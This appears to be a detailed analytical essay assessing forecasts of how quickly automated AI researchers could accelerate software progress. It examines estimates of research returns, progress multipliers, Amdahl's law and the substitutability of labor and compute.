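| 4 | 5 | 19 |
| 2 (Davidson, 2022) | 12 | 89 |
| 1.2 (Davidson, 2025) | 28 | about 520 |
| 1 | 40 | 1,200 |

As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, an r of 2 is well within their range, but 1.2 is near the edge. Their distribution for X gives only about an 8% chance that r is that low. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more pessimistic than Davidson. They think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that research needs, and that even if it started above 1, it would drop below 1 after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

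Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing growth in research effort with growth in performance. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives these results:

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish engine) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice an AI needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
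| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers includes 4. Chess has the best data and the lowest central figure, but even for chess, *Estimating Idea Production* finds only weak evidence that more research effort caused the progress, since effort may also have grown because progress was good.

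*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r in two ways for language models, which are closer to the subject. One uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, and gives a central estimate above 1, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning. But papers are a poor measure, because language models borrow ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision, and a lot of the work at AI companies never becomes a paper.

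The other method uses OpenAI's own growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by 2.3. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight, because companies spend about two thirds of their research money on it. Research input then grew 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, so r comes out just below 1. (For a company that gets no new chips at all, they would cut every estimate by another two thirds.)

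The threefold figure may be much too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates software progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. In the OpenAI calculation, 10-fold progress gives an r of 2, and the ends of the interval give 0.6 and 3.4. Uncertainty about this one input can therefore move r from well below the dividing line to more than three times its value. Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4 is still slightly above the range.

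None of this shows that an r of 4 is wrong, since the measured values are mostly about efficiency and theirs is about research skill. But r cannot independently support the 19-year estimate, because they guessed X and the r of 4 followed from that guess.

### Measuring down and measuring up

Kokotajlo and Lifland trace their disagreement with Davidson mainly to how to measure progress. Suppose a training method from 2025 replaces one from 2015. Measuring "down" means asking how much less computation the new method needs to match the AIs of 2015, while measuring "up" means asking how much more computation the old method would have needed to match the AIs of 2025. Davidson mostly measures down, then multiplies r by 2 to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the multiplier should be much larger.

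The two measurements agree if a better method saves the same share of computation at every scale. Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assumes this. In its framework, better software reduces the computation needed to train a human-level AI or, "equivalently", increases the effective compute available. It also assumes that the methods of 2020 would have been sufficient to train such an AI, given enough computing power.

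There is some evidence that savings are not equal at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 26 times less. Extrapolated to around 10²³ operations, the scale of large models, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold, though this is a bold extrapolation because none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸. If the saving grows with scale, someone who measures progress at the frontier will find far more than someone who measures it at the scale of an old, small model.

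Kokotajlo and Lifland's best argument is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still never play as well as the top engines. Some old methods may have a similar ceiling, so that no amount of computation would let them match the new ones. The improvement is then infinite if measured by how much more computation the old methods would need to match the new ones. Doubling an estimate of how much less computation the new methods need to match the old ones will not capture it.

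The best argument for measuring down is that researchers can do it, since both AIs exist and the size of each training run is known or can be estimated. Measuring up requires training a 2015 design with at least as much computing power as 2025 training runs use, which nobody has done at the frontier. Measuring up can also return any number up to infinity, which makes it hard to use in a forecast.

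Measuring up is the right method for the jump to a SIAR, because the imaginary company has a fixed stock of chips and wants a better researcher. Being able to produce last year's researcher with less computation would not give it one. Measuring down can even count progress that is useless for this purpose, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Measuring down would count this as a roughly thirtyfold improvement in efficiency, even though a company cannot distill its best model into a better one.

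Even so, the chess example supports an r of 4 less strongly than it seems to. It shows that computing power is a bad measure of large improvements in ability, but not that researchers find such improvements quickly, and in chess they took decades. The formula depends on how many years of research it takes to multiply the value of an AI's work by 3 or by 10, which nobody has measured.

The growing savings at larger scale also lead to an objection to Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the Gundlach experiments, most of the gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each became more valuable as companies built larger models. Epoch AI concludes that past estimates of r include, as researchers' contributions, progress that came from scaling up training. A company with a fixed supply of chips would not get that progress.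 However, AI improved during the year before the newsletter appeared without much growth in training computation. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains this improvement. Better data might keep helping even when the supply of chips stays the same.

It is also unclear whether smarter AIs are interchangeable with more AIs. Ho and Whitfill note that most models treat an improvement in software as an increase in the number of AI researchers, although an infinite supply of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would presumably discover very little. This affects the comparison with Davidson because twice as many researchers sharing the same chips make less than twice the progress, so a fivefold increase in speed is equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland's r would therefore be higher than 4 if measured in staff, and their disagreement with Davidson would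 be larger than the difference between the two numbers.

### The ten years of earlier research

The stock of 10 years gets much less attention than X. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "a quick estimate", based on the work done before 2025 and the time from then until early 2027. Its size matters because adding five years to a small stock is a large proportional increase, and the formula then requires two more increases of the same proportion.

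| Stock at the median researcher | Years from SAR to SIAR, if X = 5 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 years | about 120 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 30 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 19 | 4 |
| 20 years | 14 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited |

There is good reason to think 10 is too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the stock in years of work at the 2025 rate, but they measure X in years of work by the larger staff they expected in 2027. The formula adds the two as if they were in the same unit. If the staff doubled between 2025 and 2027, 10 of the 2025 years equal only 5 of the 2027 years, and the time from SAR to SIAR is 30 years rather than 19.

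The stock of past research could be even smaller. Ho and Whitfill report that AI companies have almost doubled their staff each year. When a workforce doubles every year, all its past work adds up to only 1.44 years at the current rate, which gives the first row of the table. That is an extreme case, because much of the research behind today's AI came from universities, where the number of researchers grew more slowly. But the implied r in that row is 1.1, close to Davidson's latest estimate. So counting past research differently is enough to get roughly Davidson's r from Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5 years for the first jump, without addressing the question of measuring up or down.

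The most detailed recent data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) asked two of the most successful contestants how long they had worked on six of their records. They reported about 140 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised the model's estimates by 58% because they had been too low for those six records.

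The early records cost around $200 of labor for each 1% of speed, because contestants could copy known techniques. Once those ran out, the cost rose to about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, for each 1%. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but the labor cost of finding ideas did not rise noticeably further while training became about twice as fast again.

If research in general behaved like this, each doubling would take the same amount of work as the last, and the second jump would take exactly twice as long as the first (the last row of the table, at 10 years). METR doubts that the work per doubling would stay constant over a wider range. Some of the later records also had help from AI, which could hide a rise in difficulty, and the hours are rough guesses. In an earlier note, METR (2026) says that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks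 very different from the work that matters for models above 100 billion.

The speedrun also shows how much r depends on the assumed research stock. METR estimates that contestants had spent about 330 hours before the effort needed for each improvement leveled off, and 1,650 by the end. Between those points, speed rose 2.3-fold while total hours rose fivefold, which gives an r of about 0.5. But the contestants also built on years of published research. If that research was worth 10,000 hours to them, the stock grew by only 13%, and the same records and hours give an r of about 7.

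### Beyond the human range

The formula assumes that r stays the same from the median researcher to the SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to fall in the long run, as AIs approach the limits of intelligence, but they made no adjustment for this in the jump. If r were 4 up to the SAR and 2 from then on, the 19 years would become 61. If r rose to 8 instead, perhaps because one discovery opened the way to many others, the 19 years would become 7.5 years.

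Whether r falls soon depends on how far research taste can improve beyond that of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that perfect research taste would be worth at least 1,000 times the best human's. A SIAR at about 10 times the best human would then be a third of the way to the limit on a log scale. If r declined steadily from 4 at the SAR to zero at the limit, the jump would take about 25 years, not much more than 19. But if the limit were only 20 times the best human's taste, the jump would take nearly 60 years, and if it were below 10 times, nobody could build a SIAR.

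One reason to think the limit of research ability is far above the best humans is that human ability shows no sign of leveling off at the top. The best researchers are well ahead of very good ones, and it would be an odd coincidence if the best person alive were close to the limit of what is possible. Human brains also have known inefficiencies that an AI need not share. Chess and Go programs far surpassed the best players, although board games may leave more room for improvement than choosing experiments does. Some experiments are uninformative until someone runs them at full scale, however good the researcher is at choosing them.

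Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, there would be someone whose research taste was perhaps 10 times better than that of today's best researcher, roughly a SIAR. This is hard to reconcile with their own assumption that skill is lognormally distributed. A million copies of a company with 1,700 researchers would employ 1.7 billion people. On a bell curve, the best of them would be about 6 standard deviations above the median, compared with a little over 3 for the best in one company. The gap between that person and today's best would therefore be about the same as the gap between today's best and the median, whereas a SIAR is two such gaps above today's best. One gap makes the person about 3 times as good as today's best. Reaching 10 times would require a distribution with a longer upper tail than a lognormal, and each additional standard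 deviation would then no longer multiply skill by a constant factor.

Models of research are also being applied far outside the conditions for which economists developed them. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard model describes whole economies, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. The model has no strict limit on how much work people can do at the same time, so a sudden, large increase in researchers produces almost instant progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. The human-only estimate avoids this particular problem because it assumes that the staff never grows.

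## Estimating how much AI researchers would speed up the work

The human-only estimate assumes that the staff never grows. A company that put its superhuman AI researchers (SARs) to work would in effect have 30 times the staff, all as good as its best researcher and 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that its software would then improve 25 times as fast as with human researchers alone, and 250 times as fast with superintelligent AI researchers (SIARs). With these progress multipliers, research that would take humans decades would take months.

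### What the multiplier counts

The multiplier is the number of weeks of research without AI help that would achieve as much as one week with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland count research as being without AI help if it uses no AI newer than 2024. A week with AI help achieves as much as almost half a year without it at a multiplier of 25, and almost five years at a multiplier of 250.

The multiplier is much smaller than the increase in how fast the researchers work, because the week includes hours when everyone is waiting for an experiment to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers the rule of thumb that progress is proportional to the speed of the staff to the power 0.55, times the computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If everyone works four times as fast on the same chips, progress is about 2.15 times as fast. For progress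 to be four times as fast, they would also need four times as many chips.

People also mean different things when they talk about AI making them more productive. Redwood Research points out that working ten times as fast is worth a lot more than having ten times as many colleagues, and can be worth a lot more than having AI do 90% of the work. This is a problem for every survey on the subject, because two people who give the same number may be answering different questions.

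Growth in computing power does not count towards the multiplier. If software progress became 25 times as fast while the company kept buying chips at the usual rate, AI as a whole would improve about 13 times as fast, assuming that software supplies half of ordinary progress. Redwood Research credits software with two thirds, which makes it 17 times. (The AI Futures Project has since renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", according to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*.)

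### Multiplying separate speed-ups

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways of estimating the multiplier for a SAR. They began by listing how abundant labor from superhuman coders could get more out of the same chips, and then listed what a SAR would add.

| Source of the speed-up | Superhuman coder | Further gain from a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
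| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and wasted runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots, because the AIs are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | not included | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from better researchers | not included | 1.5 to 5 |

The first row depends on how companies divide their chips among teams. Giving a company's best team all of the chips instead of 20% would make that team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took no time, the team could go about five times as fast, and it would make sense to give one project all the company's computing power for a while. The savings on bugs come from AI coders, which can check every experiment before it starts, watch it overnight and stop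 it once the result is clear.

The ranges for the coder combine to a speed-up of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced to 5. The middles of the ranges for the SAR multiply to a further factor of about 74, for a total of around 370. Their own simulation gave 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, but they rejected it because it felt too high.

Multiplying the separate savings together would overstate the total speed-up because the savings overlap. If the AIs stop an experiment after ten minutes, for example, making it smaller saves little more. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* asked five AI company researchers for their estimates, which showed the same problem. One thought that bug-free experiments would speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 5, better design by 2 to 4, smaller experiments by 10 and better priorities by 10 to 100. Multiplied together, those estimates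 give a factor of 400 to 20,000, but the same researcher said that 60 years of overall progress would take 3 years, a factor of 20. Across all five researchers, the separate speed-ups multiplied to an average of 14, while the direct estimates of overall speed-up averaged 5.

But the estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the implausible result for the SAR is a reason to lower this estimate. They kept it partly because the list ignores any help the coder would give in choosing experiments. The jump from SAR to SIAR starts at 25, so an error in the coder estimate would not change the four-month estimate.

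### Starting from faster researchers

The next calculation starts with the human staff and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the company | Effect on progress | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast on the same chips | 7 | none given |
| There are 30 times as many of them | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 |
| They are mostly copies, with the same blind spots | about 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.95 |
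| Result | 26 | 8 to 139 |

People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their work. To estimate how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. On Twitter, they asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times the computing power. Of the 185 people who answered, about 26% said less than 1.2 times as fast and 37% said more than twice as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their answers ranged from 1.01 to over 1.5 times as fast, with a median of 1.18.

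The calculation depends on the answer to the opposite question, how much slower research would go with a tenth of the computing power, which only the Slack group answered. Five people gave six answers, because one gave separate figures for theory and experiments. The answers ranged from 20% to 100% of normal speed, with a median of 60%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 60% to 40% because safety researchers use less computing power than researchers at leading AI companies. The adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a guess, and their summary attributes the 40% to the survey. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, correctly report that the Slack group answered 40% slower. At 60% of normal speed, the first step would be worth 14 instead of 7, and the SAR multiplier would be 52.

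Kokotajlo and Lifland also make an arithmetic error. If each tenfold cut in computing power reduces speed to 40%, a thirtyfold cut reduces it to 0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.477, or 26%. They write down the same formula but give the result as 22%. Correcting this raises the first step to 30 × 0.26 = 7.8 and the final multiplier from 26 to 29. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40%. Redwood Research's rule of thumb gives 6.5 for the same step, and the other exponents Redwood considers somewhat plausible give values from 2.8 to 10.8.

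Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about one more adjustment. AIs don't sleep, so an AI that does each task 30 times as fast as a person gets through well over 30 times as much in a day. Lifland therefore wanted to raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7, partly because he didn't want to extrapolate any further from a poll about a tenfold change. With Lifland's figure, the final multiplier would be 37.

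The factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers is a judgment, not a survey result. It is based on what the extra researchers could do when the chips are already busy, such as watching experiments, debating designs and working on theory. The expected gain is far less than thirtyfold because much research has to happen in sequence.

To estimate the effect of staff quality, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The question, in paraphrase, was how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was a factor of 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed before seeing the answers. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, the median was 3.25.

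A real company already employs some of its best people, so replacing the staff with SARs would not bring the whole gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would bring half the gain on a log scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. The last factor, for lost diversity, halves the result, and they describe it as a wild guess.

### Asking about the whole company

The third estimate starts from the March 2024 interviews in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described the workforce of 30 fast digital copies per person, with computing power for experiments growing as usual, and asked how long that workforce would take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years.

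| Researcher | Time with the digital workforce | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to 5 or more |

The interviewees disagreed on whether the speed-up would grow or fade over time. The geometric mean of their shortest-term answers is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the interviewers had asked about all AI progress, and software accounts for only about half of that. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 as before to account for the quality of the staff, which gave 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

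The doubling is about right. If computing power supplies half of normal progress and its contribution does not speed up, software progress has to be 9 times as fast for overall progress to be 5 times as fast. If software supplies two thirds, software progress only has to be 7 times as fast, and the multiplier for a SAR is 17 or 18.

### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 because the estimates of 26 and 24 had "surprisingly converged". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, and an error in it would push them in the same direction.

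Before any adjustment for the quality or diversity of the AIs, both calculations describe the same company, with 30 times the people at 30 times the speed. The step-by-step calculation gives a speedup of 7 × 3 = 21 times, and the interviews give 10 times. The final results are close only because Kokotajlo and Lifland halved the first for lost diversity but not the second. The AIs are the same in both cases, so the discount should apply to both or to neither.

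| Assumption | Step-by-step estimate | Estimate from interviews |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 26 | 24 |
| Diversity discount in both | 26 | 12 |
| Diversity discount in neither | 53 | 24 |
| The Slack group's median of 60%, unadjusted | 52 | 24 |
| Only research taste counts toward staff quality | 19 | 17 |

A SAR must by definition be versatile enough to match several top researchers with different strengths, which is an argument for a smaller discount. However, its copies may still all overlook the same thing.

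Some of the agreement is also luck. Even if the two methods were unbiased and independent, estimates with such wide intervals would differ by more than a factor of two about half the time. The samples are also so small that one person's answer can change the estimate a lot. The estimate from the interviews would be about 17 without the researcher who answered 20, and 33 without the one who answered 1.5.

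The respondents were also friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, members of a Slack group or contacts of the interviewers, rather than a random sample. The interviewers thought their five researchers best represented people expecting fairly quick progress. So 25 is a sensible middle value, but the evidence fits 12 or 50 nearly as well. The forecast's simulation still treats the multipliers as exact numbers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations.

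Davidson and Houlden used much of the same evidence to estimate the speed-up from having 30 copies of every employee, each working at 30 times the speed. They also tried a simple economic model, in which making researchers 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of 30, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many multiplies it by a further 2.8, for a total of 15. Although most of their methods gave between 10 and 28, they chose a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

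They were cautious partly because weaker AIs would already have made the easier discoveries by then. That is a good reason to lower their estimate, which compares the new pace with actual progress from 2020 to 2024, but not the 25, because the progress multiplier compares AIs and humans working on the same problems. If one also multiplies by 2.5 for staff quality, a median of 8 becomes 20.

Another way to reach a similar number is to imagine a slower company. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe an AI company that has one week to do research instead of a year, with the same total computing power, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than the median. They think a normal company would match its results in at most about a tenth of the year. They then imagine a company with 50 years instead of one, and 50 times the staff, all of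 them world-class. If the first change makes a tenfold difference, it would be odd for the second to make almost none. Their best guess is a factor of 20.

The comparison is not quite symmetrical. People take time to get started, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year, and losing the few best researchers may hurt more than gaining thousands of equally good ones would help. Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary workforce is also larger and faster than the minimum for a SAR. Lifland worked on both estimates, so this does not independently confirm the estimate of 25.

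People further from this work expect a smaller speedup. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that AI progress would more than triple in speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median probabilities of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, with the superforecasters' median rising to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. An AI could do that and still fall well short of a SAR, so these answers do not directly contradict the multiplier of 25. But that multiplier means overall progress at 13 times the usual speed, and most of these forecasters doubted that the speed would more than triple. Some economists and AI researchers go further and argue that slow experiments rule out multipliers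 this high.

### From 25 to 250

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland again used the survey of eight friends, but only the answer about research taste, because they reasoned that coding is no longer scarce once a company has SARs. Two gaps of 3.25 make the SIAR's taste about 10 times the best human's (3.25 × 3.25), so they multiplied the 25 by 10 to get 250.

If coding is no longer scarce above the SAR, it can hardly be scarce at the SAR, which already supplies 900 times the labor. Yet the SAR estimates use 2.5, which comes from the answer for all skills, including engineering. Using the square root of the taste answer, 1.8, instead changes the two SAR estimates to 19 and 17 and lowers the SIAR multiplier from 250 to about 180.

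Raising the ratio between the best researcher and the median one from 2 to 4 raises the SIAR's multiplier from 100 to 400. The human-only time stays at 19 years, because the ratio cancels out of that formula. Oddly, then, someone who decides that the best researchers are further ahead of their colleagues will predict a better SIAR and a shorter wait for it, unless they also lengthen the 5 years for the earlier jump.

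Squaring the ratio assumes that the second gap above the best human speeds up research as much as the gap between two groups of living researchers. The eight respondents compared two companies staffed by people working at human speed, and had no experience of anything beyond that. The definition of the multiplier also begins to fail at this level. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AIs will eventually make discoveries that humans would never have made, however long they worked. The multiplier for those discoveries is infinite, and the two writers are not sure how to average it with the rest.

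Researchers can now use measurements, as well as opinion, to estimate the value of taste within the human range. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research tasks and expresses the difference as a multiple of computing power. The tasks run on a single H100 chip, with fast and reliable scoring, while research at a leading company involves much larger experiments, many running at once.

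## Whether computing power and slow experiments limit the speed-up

The main objection to a transition of only a few months is that large experiments need chips and time, however fast the researchers think. A company with superhuman AI researchers (SARs) would have 900 times the labor but no more chips, and beyond some point the extra researchers might do little except wait for results. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this when they put the progress multiplier at 25 rather than several hundred, but their critics think this allowance is much too small.

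### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine of them for thinking and coding and one for running experiments. If AIs did all the thinking and coding in an instant, the project would still take a week. It can go ten times as fast, but no faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes n times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

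1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Even if n is infinite, the overall speed-up is only 1/s, so a large speed-up requires a very small s. With a SAR, which works 30 times as fast as a person, research as a whole could go 25 times as fast only if no more than 0.7% of the work stayed at its old speed.

Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, used Amdahl's law to challenge the entire forecast, which ends with a superintelligence that makes research go 2,000 times as fast. He pointed out that besides designing, running and interpreting experiments, people building AI collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety, and that some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. In his experience, the law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as twofold, so he called a forecast of 2,000 "pricing to perfection".

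Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, a task that takes up half of the researchers' time. If the AI chooses much better experiments, the company learns more from each one, and progress can more than double even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to a factor of two. In the ten-week project, experiments worth 2.5 times as much would turn a tenfold speed-up into a 25-fold one.

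Newman replied that this argument treats progress as the product of two factors, speed and choice, when research consists of many activities, not all of which can substitute for one another. He also expected the ability to choose good experiments to arrive well after the ability to carry them out.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered in the comments that a SAR, by definition, does the whole job of the best human researcher, including whatever AIs find hardest to learn. It would therefore do even its worst tasks about 30 times as fast as a person. Newman agreed that he had misunderstood the milestones. He had been picturing AIs that were superb at most of the work and useless at some of it, and such an AI is not yet a SAR. What he really doubted was that human researchers could turn a superhuman coder into a SAR in as little as 1.5 to 10 years. His objection therefore bears on when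 the transition starts more than on how long it lasts. (Greenblatt did not endorse the forecast either. He thought its multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long.)

Replacing human researchers with AI does not change the parts of research that neither does. Greenblatt compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing power. He expected a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, thinking a thousand times as fast, to speed up the field more than a thousandfold. AI research differs from mathematics because it requires running experiments.

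Some experiments take a long time even with plenty of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues that OpenAI's chief scientist signed in September 2026, notes that a company's largest training runs can take three months or more. A four-month transition would have time for only one run of that length. The company might instead keep improving a model it had already trained, or use more efficient methods to train an equally good one sooner, but nobody knows how much either approach would help.

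### When labor can replace chips

Economists study this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here the inputs are research labor (L) and computing power for experiments (K), and the output (Y) is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 at the start:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α is the importance of computing power at the start, and ρ describes how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimizing company will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ%.

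An elasticity of zero means that the company needs labor and chips in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per taxi, so additional labor alone achieves nothing. Above 1, labor and chips are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. Between 0 and 1, they are complements, and more labor still helps, but the speed of progress has a ceiling of α^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are.

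With 900 times the labor and the same chips, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Speed-up if compute has half the weight | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Speed-up if compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | none | 9.7 |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 300 | none | 160 |
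| infinite | 1 | 450 | none | 300 |

The same workforce might speed up research 450-fold or not at all, depending on the value of one economic parameter.

Raising the weight on computing power from half to two thirds cuts most of the speed-ups by a factor of two or three. The weight equals computing power's share of research spending if a company divides its money sensibly. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds.

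Before adjusting for the quality and diversity of the AIs, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 900 times the labor would make progress 21 times as fast. They did not use this formula, but their estimate corresponds to an elasticity of 0.94 if compute has half the weight, and 1.16 if it has two thirds.

Their figures for research with less computing power do not settle whether the speed-up has a ceiling. They estimate that research would run at 40% of its normal pace with a tenth of the computing power and at about 22% with a thirtieth. An elasticity of 0.71 fits both figures if computing power has a weight of 0.29, and would limit progress to about 22 times its normal pace. An elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling, fits almost as well, giving 40% and 26%. The people they polled were asked about only one tenfold cut, so their answers are consistent with either no ceiling or a fairly low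 one.

### Estimates from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers during that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have increased their computing power per researcher by a larger factor than relative prices changed. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

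Whitfill and Wu then measured the input differently. As models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, yet companies did not switch from experiments to researchers. This time the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

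In the table above, 900 times the labor speeds up progress about 300-fold under one answer and not at all under the other. Neither answer deserves much confidence, because the data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay.

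The biggest gap in the data is research compute, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even when prices did, which nearly guarantees an elasticity estimate near zero. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

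The ratio itself is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant over the decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

The estimate of 2.58 also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which would make labor and compute complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but their argument depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1. With data from 2020 onward only, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. And if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting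 for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

Both estimates also come from a decade in which computing power per researcher rose steeply. With SARs, it would suddenly fall by a factor of 900. The formula treats a rise and a fall alike, but finding a use for extra chips may be much easier than working with fewer.

### Epoch AI and Forethought

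Because there is so little evidence from AI research itself, people have argued from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. They wrote that if AI research were similar, an explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

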